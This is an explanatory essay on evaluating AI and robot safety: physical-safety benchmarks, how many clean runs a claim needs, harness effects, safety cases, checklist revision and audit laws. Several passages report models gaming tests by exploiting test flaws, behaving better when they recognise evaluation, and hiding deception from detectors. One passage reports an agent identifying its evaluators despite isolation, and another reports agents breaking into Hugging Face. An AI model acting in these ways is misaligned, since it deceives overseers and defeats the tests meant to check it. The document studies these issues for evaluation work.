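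Evaluators can still base a test on the theory. If a developer claims that its robot asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar, the evaluator can show it pairs of scenes that look almost the same but require different actions, such as a dry socket and a wet one.

### Benchmarks of physical safety

A robot has to recognise a danger before it can ask about it. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduces ASIMOV, a benchmark that tests whether AI models understand physical danger in realistic situations. It also tests robot constitutions, which are safety rules written in ordinary language and given to a model before it answers. Automatically amending these rules could bring the models' answers closer to the desired ones.

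*Gemini Robotics* (2025), a report on Google DeepMind's robot models, uses ASIMOV to test the company's own systems. Some of ASIMOV's questions come from real injury records, so they cover accidents that a developer might not have thought of. But a model that correctly answers a written question about a hot pan may still fail to detect one through a camera.

*SafeAgentBench* (2024) tests whether agents refuse dangerous household tasks and what they do when they don't refuse. The most cautious of nine agents refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks, and five refused none. An agent may complete few hazardous tasks because it plans poorly rather than because it is cautious, so *SafeAgentBench* compares them with safe tasks of similar complexity. Suppose an agent completes 60% of the safe tasks and 45% of the hazardous ones it did not refuse. If planning is equally hard in both, the agent deliberately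 avoided danger in about a quarter of those hazardous tasks, since 0.60 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.45.

Results also depend on how the task is worded. *SafeMind* (2025) ran SafeAgentBench with GPT-4o as the language model behind several agents. When instructions were detailed, one of these agents, LLM-Planner, refused 37.0% of hazardous tasks and carried out 32.3%. When instructions were abstract, it refused only 13.3% and carried out 36.8%. On long tasks that included a risky part, it finished 42% safely and 8% unsafely, and left half incomplete. An evaluator who counted only unsafe completions would overrate this agent.

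A newer benchmark, described in the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), contains 1,350 hazardous tasks and scores perception, planning and execution separately, which helps developers find the cause of a failure. For example, if the robot failed because it didn't see the metal bowl, teaching its language model about microwaves won't fix the problem.

### A test for an unsure robot

An evaluator can combine these ideas in one test, starting in a simulator or with harmless props. The test should include clear instructions as well as difficult ones, because otherwise a robot that asks about everything would get a perfect score.

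| Scene | Good behaviour | Mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|
| "Wipe the table", with one table | Wipes it | Asks which table |
| "Throw away the old box", with two boxes | Asks which one, and lists only those two | Picks one, or offers to throw away a bag |
| "Use the soft brush", but it is missing | Looks in the cupboard, then reports that it is missing | Uses the wire brush |
| "Mop along the wall", beside an open socket | Keeps away and explains why | Mops past the socket |
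| "Stop", while a bucket is filling | Turns off the tap, then stops | Leaves the tap running |

The evaluator should report harm, needless questions and completed tasks separately, because a single total could hide an injury behind many clean tables. Liang and colleagues provide useful definitions for two of the possible errors:

overask rate = clear tasks on which the robot is unsure / all clear tasks

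overstep rate = cases where the robot is sure but wrong / all cases where it is sure

Suppose a robot asks about 15 of 100 clear tasks, so its overask rate is 15%. In the whole test, it acts without asking 200 times and is wrong in 12 of those cases, so its overstep rate is 6%. If two of the 12 mistakes could have hurt someone, the evaluator should describe those two individually.

In some test runs, the person who answers the robot's questions should reply late, give a wrong answer or not reply at all. KnowNo's guarantee assumes correct answers, so these runs let evaluators see how the robot behaves without that guarantee. The robot should wait in a safe position while it has no answer, and question any answer that would lead it to a wet socket.

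An evaluator with grey-box access can also check the guarantee directly, using new scenes from the building where the robot will work, with the right step marked before the robot sees them. If the target is 85%, the robot's set should include the right step in about 170 of 200 scenes. Fewer than 160 would be hard to explain by chance and would suggest that the developer needs to recalibrate.

### Software agents about to delete data

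Software agents face the same choice. Suppose a company tells an agent to delete its old customer records, and the agent finds two tables, "customers_old" and "customers_2019". It can pick one, look for more information, ask or stop. Looking takes little effort here, because the agent can check when somebody last used each table and list what a command would delete before running it.

Unlike a robot with a wire brush, a software agent can often make a deletion reversible. It can move the records to a holding area for 30 days, or make a backup and check that it works. But the agent may be wrong about what it can undo, for example if the only backup is on the disk it is about to erase. Several harmless-looking steps can also add up to an irreversible one, such as shortening how long the company keeps backups and then deleting the table a week later.

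KnowNo's rule would not prevent a bad deletion. If the model gave "delete customers_2019" a confidence of 0.90 and no other option passed the threshold, the agent would delete the table without asking, even if the company would never recover from a mistake. Developers should therefore require approval for irreversible actions however confident the model is. Separate software should enforce this, because an agent that misjudges a deletion may also misjudge whether it needs approval.

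Too many requests for approval would weaken this protection. People at the software company that He and colleagues studied often approved code changes without a comment, and they may treat an agent's requests the same way. They are more likely to stop and check if the agent asks to delete 48,000 records that someone used yesterday than if it only asks "Proceed?"

Stopping can do damage here too. An agent that halts halfway through moving records may leave some of them in neither place, and one that halts while it has a table locked may prevent the company from taking orders. To test for this, an evaluator can interrupt the agent at different points while it works on a copy of the system with invented data. Other tests could include tables with confusing names, a backup that doesn't work and a command that deletes more than the user asked for. The evaluator would count unrecoverable records,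 needless requests for approval and completed tasks.

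## What a passed test does and does not show

Suppose an evaluator runs the cleaning robot beside an open socket 300 times, and the wet mop never touches the socket. The robot has passed, but its mop may still touch a socket once in every 200 jobs on average. A robot with that failure rate would get through 300 runs without a mistake about 22% of the time.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

If a robot fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably plausible after a clean test:

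(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs the bound is 3/300, so the evaluator can claim a failure rate under 1%. Claiming a rate under 0.1% would take 3,000 clean runs.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean runs needed | Time at ten minutes per run |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 100 | About 300 | 50 hours |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 3 weeks, day and night |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 7 months, day and night |

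If one run fails, the evaluator needs about 475 runs in total to support the claim that the failure rate is under 1%. If the developer repairs the fault, the count should start again from zero, because the earlier runs tested the robot as it was before the repair.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years, because it would need about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving. Injuries are more common, so a few million miles without one would show that self-driving cars were no worse on that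 measure. But real cars will not have perfect records, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety for deaths and injuries.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher replying on a system-safety mailing list considers it unrealistic to judge a car only by its miles. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and test miles add to the confidence those precautions justify. Suppose a review of the code for the robot's shield leaves the evaluator 90% sure that the mop never touches sockets, with a 10% chance that a hidden fault causes contact in 1% of jobs. After 300 clean runs, the chance of a fault drops to about 0.5%. But if the fault instead causes contact in only one job in 10,000, the same runs reduce its probability only from 10% to 9.7%.

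### Correlated runs and repeated attempts

The 3/n rule assumes independent runs. If an evaluator tests ten rooms 30 times each, and every room either always causes a failure or never does, the test has only ten independent results. The upper bound is then about 26%. A common approximation covers the cases in between:

effective runs = runs / (1 + (runs per room − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between results in the same room. Even if ρ is only 0.1, the 300 runs give about as much information as 77 independent runs, and the bound rises to about 4%. An evaluator can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, because every result is the same. Using 300 different rooms, or at least many more than ten, is therefore better.

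Random sampling can leave out the dangerous cases. If one job in 100 is beside a socket, 300 random jobs will include about three of them. If all 300 runs are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% for all jobs but 63% for jobs beside sockets.

A developer that can repeat a test may also pass by luck. A robot that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. If the developer runs 20 batches of 100, it has a 62% chance of getting at least one failure-free batch to show the evaluator. The evaluator should fix the number of runs beforehand and count all of them.

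Repetition also makes rare failures likely after release. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each do ten jobs a day beside sockets would average about one contact a day. An attacker can also keep trying until a trick works. If a trick has a 1% chance of making the robot spray water at a socket, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. At $2 per attempt, this attack would cost about $200 on average.

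### Two scores for one model on one day

A result also depends on the test harness, the software that gives a system its tasks and tools and collects its answers. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which an AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal for itself, is not a safety test, but it shows unusually clearly how much the harness matters. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model under two harnesses. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features designed by OpenAI to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

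| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Even with reasoning turned off, the second harness gave a score 34 points above the best result in the standard one, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a large improvement. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

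Both of Astra's scores are valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other harness to see how well a model performs with its developer's own features. An evaluator who wants to show that a model cannot do something dangerous needs the strongest realistic setup, because a weak harness can make a capable model look harmless.

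The computing budget has a similar effect. OpenAI's playbook cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result was a lower limit on what the model could do. OpenAI's advice on testing dangerous capabilities is not obviously self-serving, because although the company benefits from harnesses that make its models look capable, a higher score on these tests is bad news for it.

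Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to read samples of what a system did, including its successes.

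The evaluator should test the cleaning robot with the same camera software, memory and retry rules that customers will receive. A language model that chooses well from typed descriptions in a chat window may do worse on the robot if the robot's software discards the last ten steps.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a test than it would in use because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model, part of a 2025 project on covert behaviour. When researchers removed passages in which the model reasoned about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Editing the model's reasoning might have disturbed its behaviour in other ways, but this is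 a less likely explanation because the two edits had opposite effects.

Reading a model's written reasoning can miss some of this awareness. Anthropic examined the internal activations of its Claude Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned such awareness in only 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed activations linked to evaluation awareness in this model and in Claude Opus 4.6, some forms of misaligned behaviour became more common.

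Awareness of being tested does not always change a model's behaviour, though. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, even though 52% of the samples showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples. But according to FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Lu Wang of the University of Michigan found a wide gap between how often other models complied when monitored and when they believed nobody was watching. The gap grew as the stated chance of monitoring rose.

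Apollo wants evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present and affects every black-box result. This is a precaution rather than a finding, and Apollo's own work would benefit from the deeper access it recommends. But it is hard to make a test look real. In an April 2026 AISI experiment, an agent in an isolated test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one human operator, despite measures to prevent this.

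Checks of code and data are less vulnerable to a model behaving differently in a test. If a programmer swapped the two terms of the robot's reward, or a floor label in the data is wrong, the error is still there when an evaluator inspects the file. The exceptions are parts of these checks that use a language model, such as an AI grader or an AI code reviewer, because that model might also behave differently in a test. Tests of distribution shift and of behaviour when unsure are more vulnerable, because the robot's language model chooses the actions that the evaluator scores. An evaluator can make these tests more realistic by copying scenes from ordinary jobs, then compare the results with the robot's records from customers' offices.

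### A scorecard for the cleaning robot

An evaluator who has finished all four checks might report the invented results below. The evaluator set the minimums before testing.

| Check | Result | Plausible range | Minimum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Tests caught 45 of 50 planted bugs | 78–97% caught | At least 75% caught | Met |
| Training data | 8 wrong labels in a sample of 400 | 1–4% wrong | At most 5% wrong | Met |
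| Distribution shift | Right step in 400 of 500 wet rooms, the worst group | 76–83% right | At least 90% right | Missed |
| Safe exploration | No contact in 300 simulated jobs beside sockets | 0–1% with contact | At most 0.1% with contact | Not shown |

The four results are 90%, 98%, 80% and 100%, and their average is 92%. The average doesn't show the poor result in wet rooms. If the mop had touched a socket once, the average would have fallen only to 91.9%.

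Taking the lowest score draws attention to the wet rooms, but that score would still be 80 if the robot touched a socket. The ML Test Score can use the lowest of its four part scores because all four parts award points on the same scale, but the percentages here measure different things. A dataset with 98% correct labels may be good enough, while a robot that avoids sockets 98% of the time is far too dangerous.

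Setting a separate minimum for each check lets the evaluator require more where a mistake would do more harm. It also allows the verdict "not shown", which is missing from the other two methods because 300 clean runs count as a perfect score under both. The robot needs about 3,000 clean runs to meet this minimum. At the workshop in Seoul, Stephan Rabanser said that aviation, nuclear and automotive engineers likewise certify systems on several dimensions, never on a single accuracy figure.

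Minimums have drawbacks too. Somebody has to choose them, and a pass doesn't distinguish a robot that barely meets all four from one that far exceeds them. More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of four independent checks has a 5% chance of failing a good robot, the robot has a 19% chance of failing at least one.

### When one check depends on another

A gap in the training data can appear as a failure under distribution shift. Suppose the robot's floor photographs are all labeled correctly, but none were taken at night. The photographs pass a label check, but the robot performs badly in dim rooms. The evaluator can test whether the missing night photographs are the cause by having the developer add some, retrain the model and test it in other dim rooms. If the score doesn't improve, the fault may be in the code, for example in software that brightens pictures during training but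 not on the robot.

A robot can also pass every test and still be dangerous. Suppose the evaluator tests the shield in a simulator that supplies the exact position of every socket, and the shield works. The image software passes its own test, which checks whether it recognises floors in dim light but not whether it recognises sockets. At night the software misses a socket, so the shield doesn't block the mop.

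Multiplying failure rates can make such a system look much safer than it is. If two safeguards each fail in 1% of jobs, and the failures are independent, both fail in one job in 10,000. But if darkness causes both failures, they happen together in one job in 100. Similarly, when FAR.AI's team attacks frontier models, it often finds that every layer of safeguards fails except one, so a single new technique could defeat the whole system.

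### Checklists and safety cases

The four checks form a checklist, which an evaluator can apply to many systems in the same way. A safety case instead starts from a claim about one system in one setting and gives a structured argument for it. For the robot, the claim might be that its mop will not touch a socket in a particular company's offices. The argument would need at least four supporting claims:

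- The image software detects every type of socket in those offices, by day and by night.
- The shield keeps the mop at least 20 centimetres from every socket the software detects.
- The wheels never slip farther than the shield's safety margin allows.
- If the camera fails, the robot lifts its mop and stops.

The developer then has to provide evidence for each claim. Writing down the first claim would probably reveal that nobody had tested socket detection at night, which the checklist missed. At the Seoul workshop, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI proposed a similar approach, in which developers build systems from parts they can test separately and use those results to argue that the whole system is safe. Such an argument could support a claim about failures too rare to observe directly, but only if it covers how the parts interact.

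A safety case can also sound more convincing than it should. If an argument needs four independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 81%. The developer usually writes the case and may choose favorable evidence. Evaluators also need more expertise to judge an argument than to check whether a developer ran a test, and two developers' arguments may be hard to compare.

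AISI has published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Such an argument depends heavily on the test harness, since a model may fail only because the evaluator gave it poor tools or too little computing power. A sensible compromise is to require results from all four checks in every safety case and give the evaluator time to look for flaws in the argument. A small developer may only be able to afford the checklist, which is still better than an argument unsupported by tests.

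### Misuse, hidden aims and bad objectives

Passing all four checks does not rule out several kinds of danger, including misuse. A burglar could ask the robot to describe the office's locks, and it might do so accurately. To find this problem, an evaluator has to act as the burglar and see whether the robot refuses.

A passed test also does not rule out a hidden aim, which is a goal that a model pursues while concealing it from its developer. Such a model might behave perfectly whenever it detects signs of a test. The code check could find a reward that encourages deception, and the data check might find examples that teach it, but neither is designed to find the aim itself. Apollo wants evaluators to look for deceptive goals in a model's activations. But Chris Cundy of FAR.AI found that penalising a model during training whenever a detector of this kind flagged deception could teach the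 model to hide the deception. With some settings, the training produced honest behaviour instead.

The four checks also do not test whether the developer chose a good objective, so a robot whose reward includes no penalty for breaking vases could pass them all. A full evaluation would also test for misuse, deception and side effects. An evaluator who runs only the four checks should say so in the report, because a reader may take "passed" to mean that the robot is safe in general.

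### Whether anyone can certify an AI system yet

In October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the science as "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. AISI still considered such evaluations useful for checking companies' claims, finding weaknesses and keeping governments informed.

Two years later, AISI still seems to see certification as premature. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which AISI published on 12 October, proposes that AISI and developers work out shared practices. These might eventually feed into official standards, but AISI does not plan to make them compulsory. A certificate normally needs an agreed standard, and evaluators are still working out their methods. The international network that AISI belongs to published its first best-practice guidance only in July 2026.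 The network's further work will focus particularly on agents' capabilities, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The main argument for certifying anyway is that people are already buying and using these systems. A hospital choosing a cleaning robot has to decide now, and an independent certificate with a narrow scope would be more useful than the manufacturer's assurance. Gleave wants every developer to adopt a technical standard that would give more than 99% confidence that a system is safe. But he also says the field currently has no quantified reliability, so his proposal is a research goal rather than a standard evaluators could apply today.

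Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, propose certifying the firms that test AI systems instead of the systems. AISI would help set the requirements, and Britain's national accreditation service would certify firms that met them. This avoids one obstacle, AISI's lack of legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. But an accredited firm would still depend on developers for access, and accreditation can't make up for test methods that nobody has validated.

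A certificate for the robot is defensible if it covers only what the evaluator tested. It could state that the robot, running a particular software version, touched no sockets in 300 simulated jobs, and name the harness and the room types. Customers might still read it as a promise of safety, so the certificate should also state the 1% upper bound and the failure in wet rooms.

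## How the checklist is revised as techniques change

A certificate from 2026 may mean little by 2028, even if the evaluator did everything right, because developers may train robots in new ways and the old test rooms may have become easy. Evaluators have to change the tests to keep measuring the right things, but if they change everything at once, they can't tell whether systems are getting safer.

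### What stays fixed and what changes

The claim an evaluator wants to support should change much less often than the methods for supporting it. For example, the claim "The robot does no irreversible harm while it learns" made sense before anyone steered robots with language models, and it will still make sense if something replaces those models.

| Part of the checklist | Example for the cleaning robot | A good reason to change it |
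|---|---|---|
| Claim | No irreversible harm while learning | People decide that another kind of harm matters too |
| Threshold | Contact in at most 0.1% of jobs beside sockets | A larger fleet would cause more accidents at the same rate |
| Test | 3,000 simulated jobs in 300 rooms | Developers have seen the rooms |
| Tool | The simulator | A newer one represents wet floors better |

Thresholds need the most protection, because a developer whose robot has just failed a test will want a looser one. Whoever maintains the checklist should publish the reason for any change and should not apply a looser threshold to a system already under test.

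### Four reasons to revise a test

One reason to revise the checklist is that every system passes one of its tests. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Once the best models all score near the maximum, evaluators can't use the test to tell which is better or how much more the models can do.

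If every robot passes a safety test, such as staying away from sockets, that may be good news. The evaluator should still keep the test to catch any later robot that fails, and add harder rooms. But once every model passes a test for dangerous capabilities, the evaluator can no longer use it to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

A test may also be too short for current systems or turn out to contain a mistake. Both happened to METR's time horizons in 2026. The SWE-bench audits also found faults in the tests.

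Failures in use are another reason to revise the checklist. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an evaluator would want the safe exploration check to include a search for routes out of the test environment, including any missing from the shield's list. A single report that the office robot had thrown out somebody's plant could also prompt a revision.

A new training method can create a fault that no existing test covers. For example, Breck and colleagues' 2017 checklist has no test for a grader, which scores a model's answers during training. Reinforcement learning has since driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so a faulty grader now matters far more. Similarly, once developers began training models on other models' output, they needed to record which model produced it.

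### METR's revisions in 2026

In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which amounts to the following:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here h is the model's horizon, t is the time the task takes a person, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the odds of success on a three-hour task are 4 to 1, or an 80% chance.

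To find h, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released on 29 January, enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228. The larger test has 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

The larger test soon became too short as well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called it nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where it would start to fail. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours. On 8 May, 99 days after releasing the larger test, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

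METR also found that its program had wrongly penalised steep curves, making every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so their estimated horizons were too long. Correcting this on 3 March reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how sensitive the results had become to modelling assumptions. In one experiment, the analyst gave Opus 4.6 a perfect record on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, although it had failed a few of them. Its estimated horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, because those failures had been flattening the curve used for the estimate. A score that falls when a system does better is a sign that the test needs revision. Still, most reasonable alternative assumptions gave results within METR's published ranges, so readers who paid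 attention to those ranges were not badly misled.

METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, so evaluators can't yet leave the revision of their tests to AI. Open-ended tasks also make revision harder, because people have to judge the answers and some judges may be stricter than others.

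### How product standards change

Older schemes for testing products have dealt with the same problem on very different schedules.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who decides on changes | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Safety of autonomous products, such as self-driving cars | A technical committee of the standards body UL Standards & Engagement | Irregular, with editions in 2020, 2022 and 2023 |
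| UL 3115 | Products that contain AI | UL Solutions, a testing company | As needed |
| Euro NCAP | Crash and safety ratings for new cars | Its members, including governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups | Every three years from 2026 |
| ISO standards | Almost everything, including data quality for AI | National standards bodies, by vote | Review at least every five years |

ISO reviews each standard at least every five years and decides whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. Members can start a revision earlier, but METR's enlarged test became unreliable for the best models in just over three months. The ISO schedule suits definitions and general claims but is much too slow for test questions.

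UL 4600 avoids part of this difficulty by requiring a safety case instead of a fixed set of tests. The developer has to collect evidence while the product is in use and update the safety case when that evidence contradicts it. An evaluator can therefore demand a test for a new failure without waiting for the next edition of the standard.

UL 3115 is an "outline of investigation", which UL Solutions can issue without the consensus vote that a full standard needs. This makes it quick to change. But UL Solutions also earns money by certifying products that meet the requirements it sets.

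Euro NCAP's car safety tests are probably the best model for revising the four checks. Carmakers know roughly when the tests will change and have time to prepare, while outsiders decide what the tests contain. However, Euro NCAP's three-year revision cycle would be too long for frontier AI.

### A workable procedure

Whoever keeps the checklist could revise it as follows:

1. Give every version a number, and publish what changed and why. A corrected error might turn version 2.0 into 2.1, and a new set of tests would make it 3.0. METR keeps a dated log of this kind and still displays results from its original test.
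2. Run the old and new tests on the same systems, changing one thing at a time where possible. When METR changed its tasks and its test harness together, it also ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses. Only two scored significantly differently, so the harness explained little of the overall change.
3. Publish the kinds of test but keep most of the items private. Have somebody other than their author check them, since outsiders can't report mistakes in questions they never see. Replace items that a developer may have recorded.
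4. Put an expiry date on every result. Under the EU AI Act, certificates from outside assessors last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. For a robot that doesn't learn in use, one year seems more sensible.
5. State in advance which changes to the system end a result early.

The fifth step matters because developers change their systems constantly, and evaluators can't repeat everything each time. METR's runs for one model should take about a day, but a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because software breaks and people have to check suspicious successes. A retesting rule for the robot might look like this:

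| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Any further training | Data check on the new examples, wet rooms and other shift tests, scenes in which the robot should ask |
| A different language model | All tests of the complete robot, and the data check if the developer has the data |
| A new camera | Shift tests, and the calibration that determines when the robot asks |
| New serving software or chips | Comparison of answers to the same prompts |
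| An edited shield or movement layer | Code tests, and the runs beside sockets, starting again from zero |
| A different paint colour | Nothing |

Developers will describe some important changes as minor. The evaluator should therefore also run a short, fixed set of tests after every release, and repeat the full check if the results differ by more than chance would explain. These tests won't detect a rare failure, so changes to the shield need the full number of runs.

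The EU AI Act takes a similar approach. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but if the system keeps learning in use, changes that the developer planned for in the first assessment don't count. The first assessor therefore has to judge changes that haven't happened yet.

### Comparing results over time

Frequent revision makes it hard to tell whether systems have become safer. Euro NCAP gave the Fiat Punto five stars in 2005 and none in 2017. The rating fell because Euro NCAP had tightened its requirements and begun to reward equipment that the Punto lacked, such as automatic braking, not because the car had become more dangerous in a crash. A buyer who saw only the stars could not have known this, so every score needs the checklist's version number next to it.

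Side-by-side testing recovers part of the comparison. These are some of METR's results for the same models on its old and new tests:

| Model | Horizon, old test | Horizon, new test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

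Older models scored lower on the new test and newer models scored higher, so no single conversion factor would turn the old results into the new ones. Progress since 2023 also looked faster, with the time horizon doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the new test measures a slightly different quantity. A written description of the tasks a test should represent would reduce such drift.

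Keeping some items unchanged also helps evaluators check whether a change in a score comes from the model or the test. METR reports that it left 102 of its original 170 tasks unedited, which is enough for this check. But it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Evaluators could ask developers to keep old models available for retesting.

When a test changes, new scores can't be compared directly with old ones, which is a reason to revise on a schedule and keep the old test running for a while. Using only a test that has become too easy for current systems would keep scores comparable but hide the differences that matter.

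### Developers who train towards the list

Once a checklist is public, developers can improve their scores without making their systems safer. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, argues that METR's original test was easy to game in 2025. The leading models had time horizons between one and four hours, but the test had only 14 tasks in that range, and the topic of each task was public. A developer could raise its score by training on similar tasks, even without intending to.

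METR checked whether its public tasks had distorted the results. About 15% of the 228 tasks are public, and leaving them out changed most models' horizons by only 5–10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Most of the difference came from one kind of optimisation problem. METR suspects that the model is simply good at these problems, and that a few tasks can have a large effect. An outsider can't confirm either explanation without seeing the training data.

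Training towards a checklist can be useful. If a developer reads "keeps a wet mop away from sockets" and trains its robot to do so in thousands of varied rooms, the checklist has helped make the robot safer. The score misleads only if the robot has learned the specific rooms used in the test, so evaluators should keep those rooms private.

The code and data checks are less exposed to this problem. A developer who corrects labels to prepare for a random sample ends up with better labels, as long as they can't predict which ones the evaluator will draw. Unit tests are easier to exploit, because a developer who knows which bugs the evaluator plants can write tests for only those bugs. The evaluator should therefore choose new bugs each time.

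Keeping a test private only partly prevents developers from tuning their systems to it, because they can learn from repeated scores which changes help, even if they never see a question. Limiting the number of attempts slows this.

### Who writes the tests under recent laws

California and Illinois passed laws on AI audits in 2026, but neither state wrote a list of technical tests. The EU leaves most of the detail to standards bodies.

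| Law | Who chooses the tests | Who revises the rules | Must a developer undergo an audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, in its own safety framework | The developer, at least once a year | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer |
| California SB 813 | The verifiers, who propose their own methods | A state agency sets and revises the criteria for verifiers | No |
| California AB 1405 | The auditor, using industry standards where they exist | Mostly the bodies that write those standards | No, but auditors must register |
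| EU AI Act | European standards bodies and developers | European standards bodies, at the European Commission's request | Only for some systems |

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have AI safety laws, but only Illinois requires an independent audit. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a certain amount of computation. Each company writes a framework in which it sets its own danger thresholds, states what would make it update the framework, and explains when a changed model counts as "substantially modified". It must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

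An auditor reports once a year on whether the company has substantially complied with these requirements. The audit therefore mainly checks whether the company follows its own rules, so a company with weak thresholds could still get a good report. The framework also covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and leaves out smaller accidents, such as a cleaning robot putting a mop in an electrical socket.

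Under the Act, developers have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in immediate danger. These reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, but from 2029 the state's emergency management agency will publish an anonymised summary of them each year and may recommend changes to the Act. An evaluator who relied on that summary could wait more than a year to learn of a failure that should have changed the tests.

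Under California's SB 813, the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations". The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must regularly review its criteria and revise them as technology and best practice change, but the law sets no interval. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis by the California State Assembly, would have created a standards and safety commission, but the final law does not.

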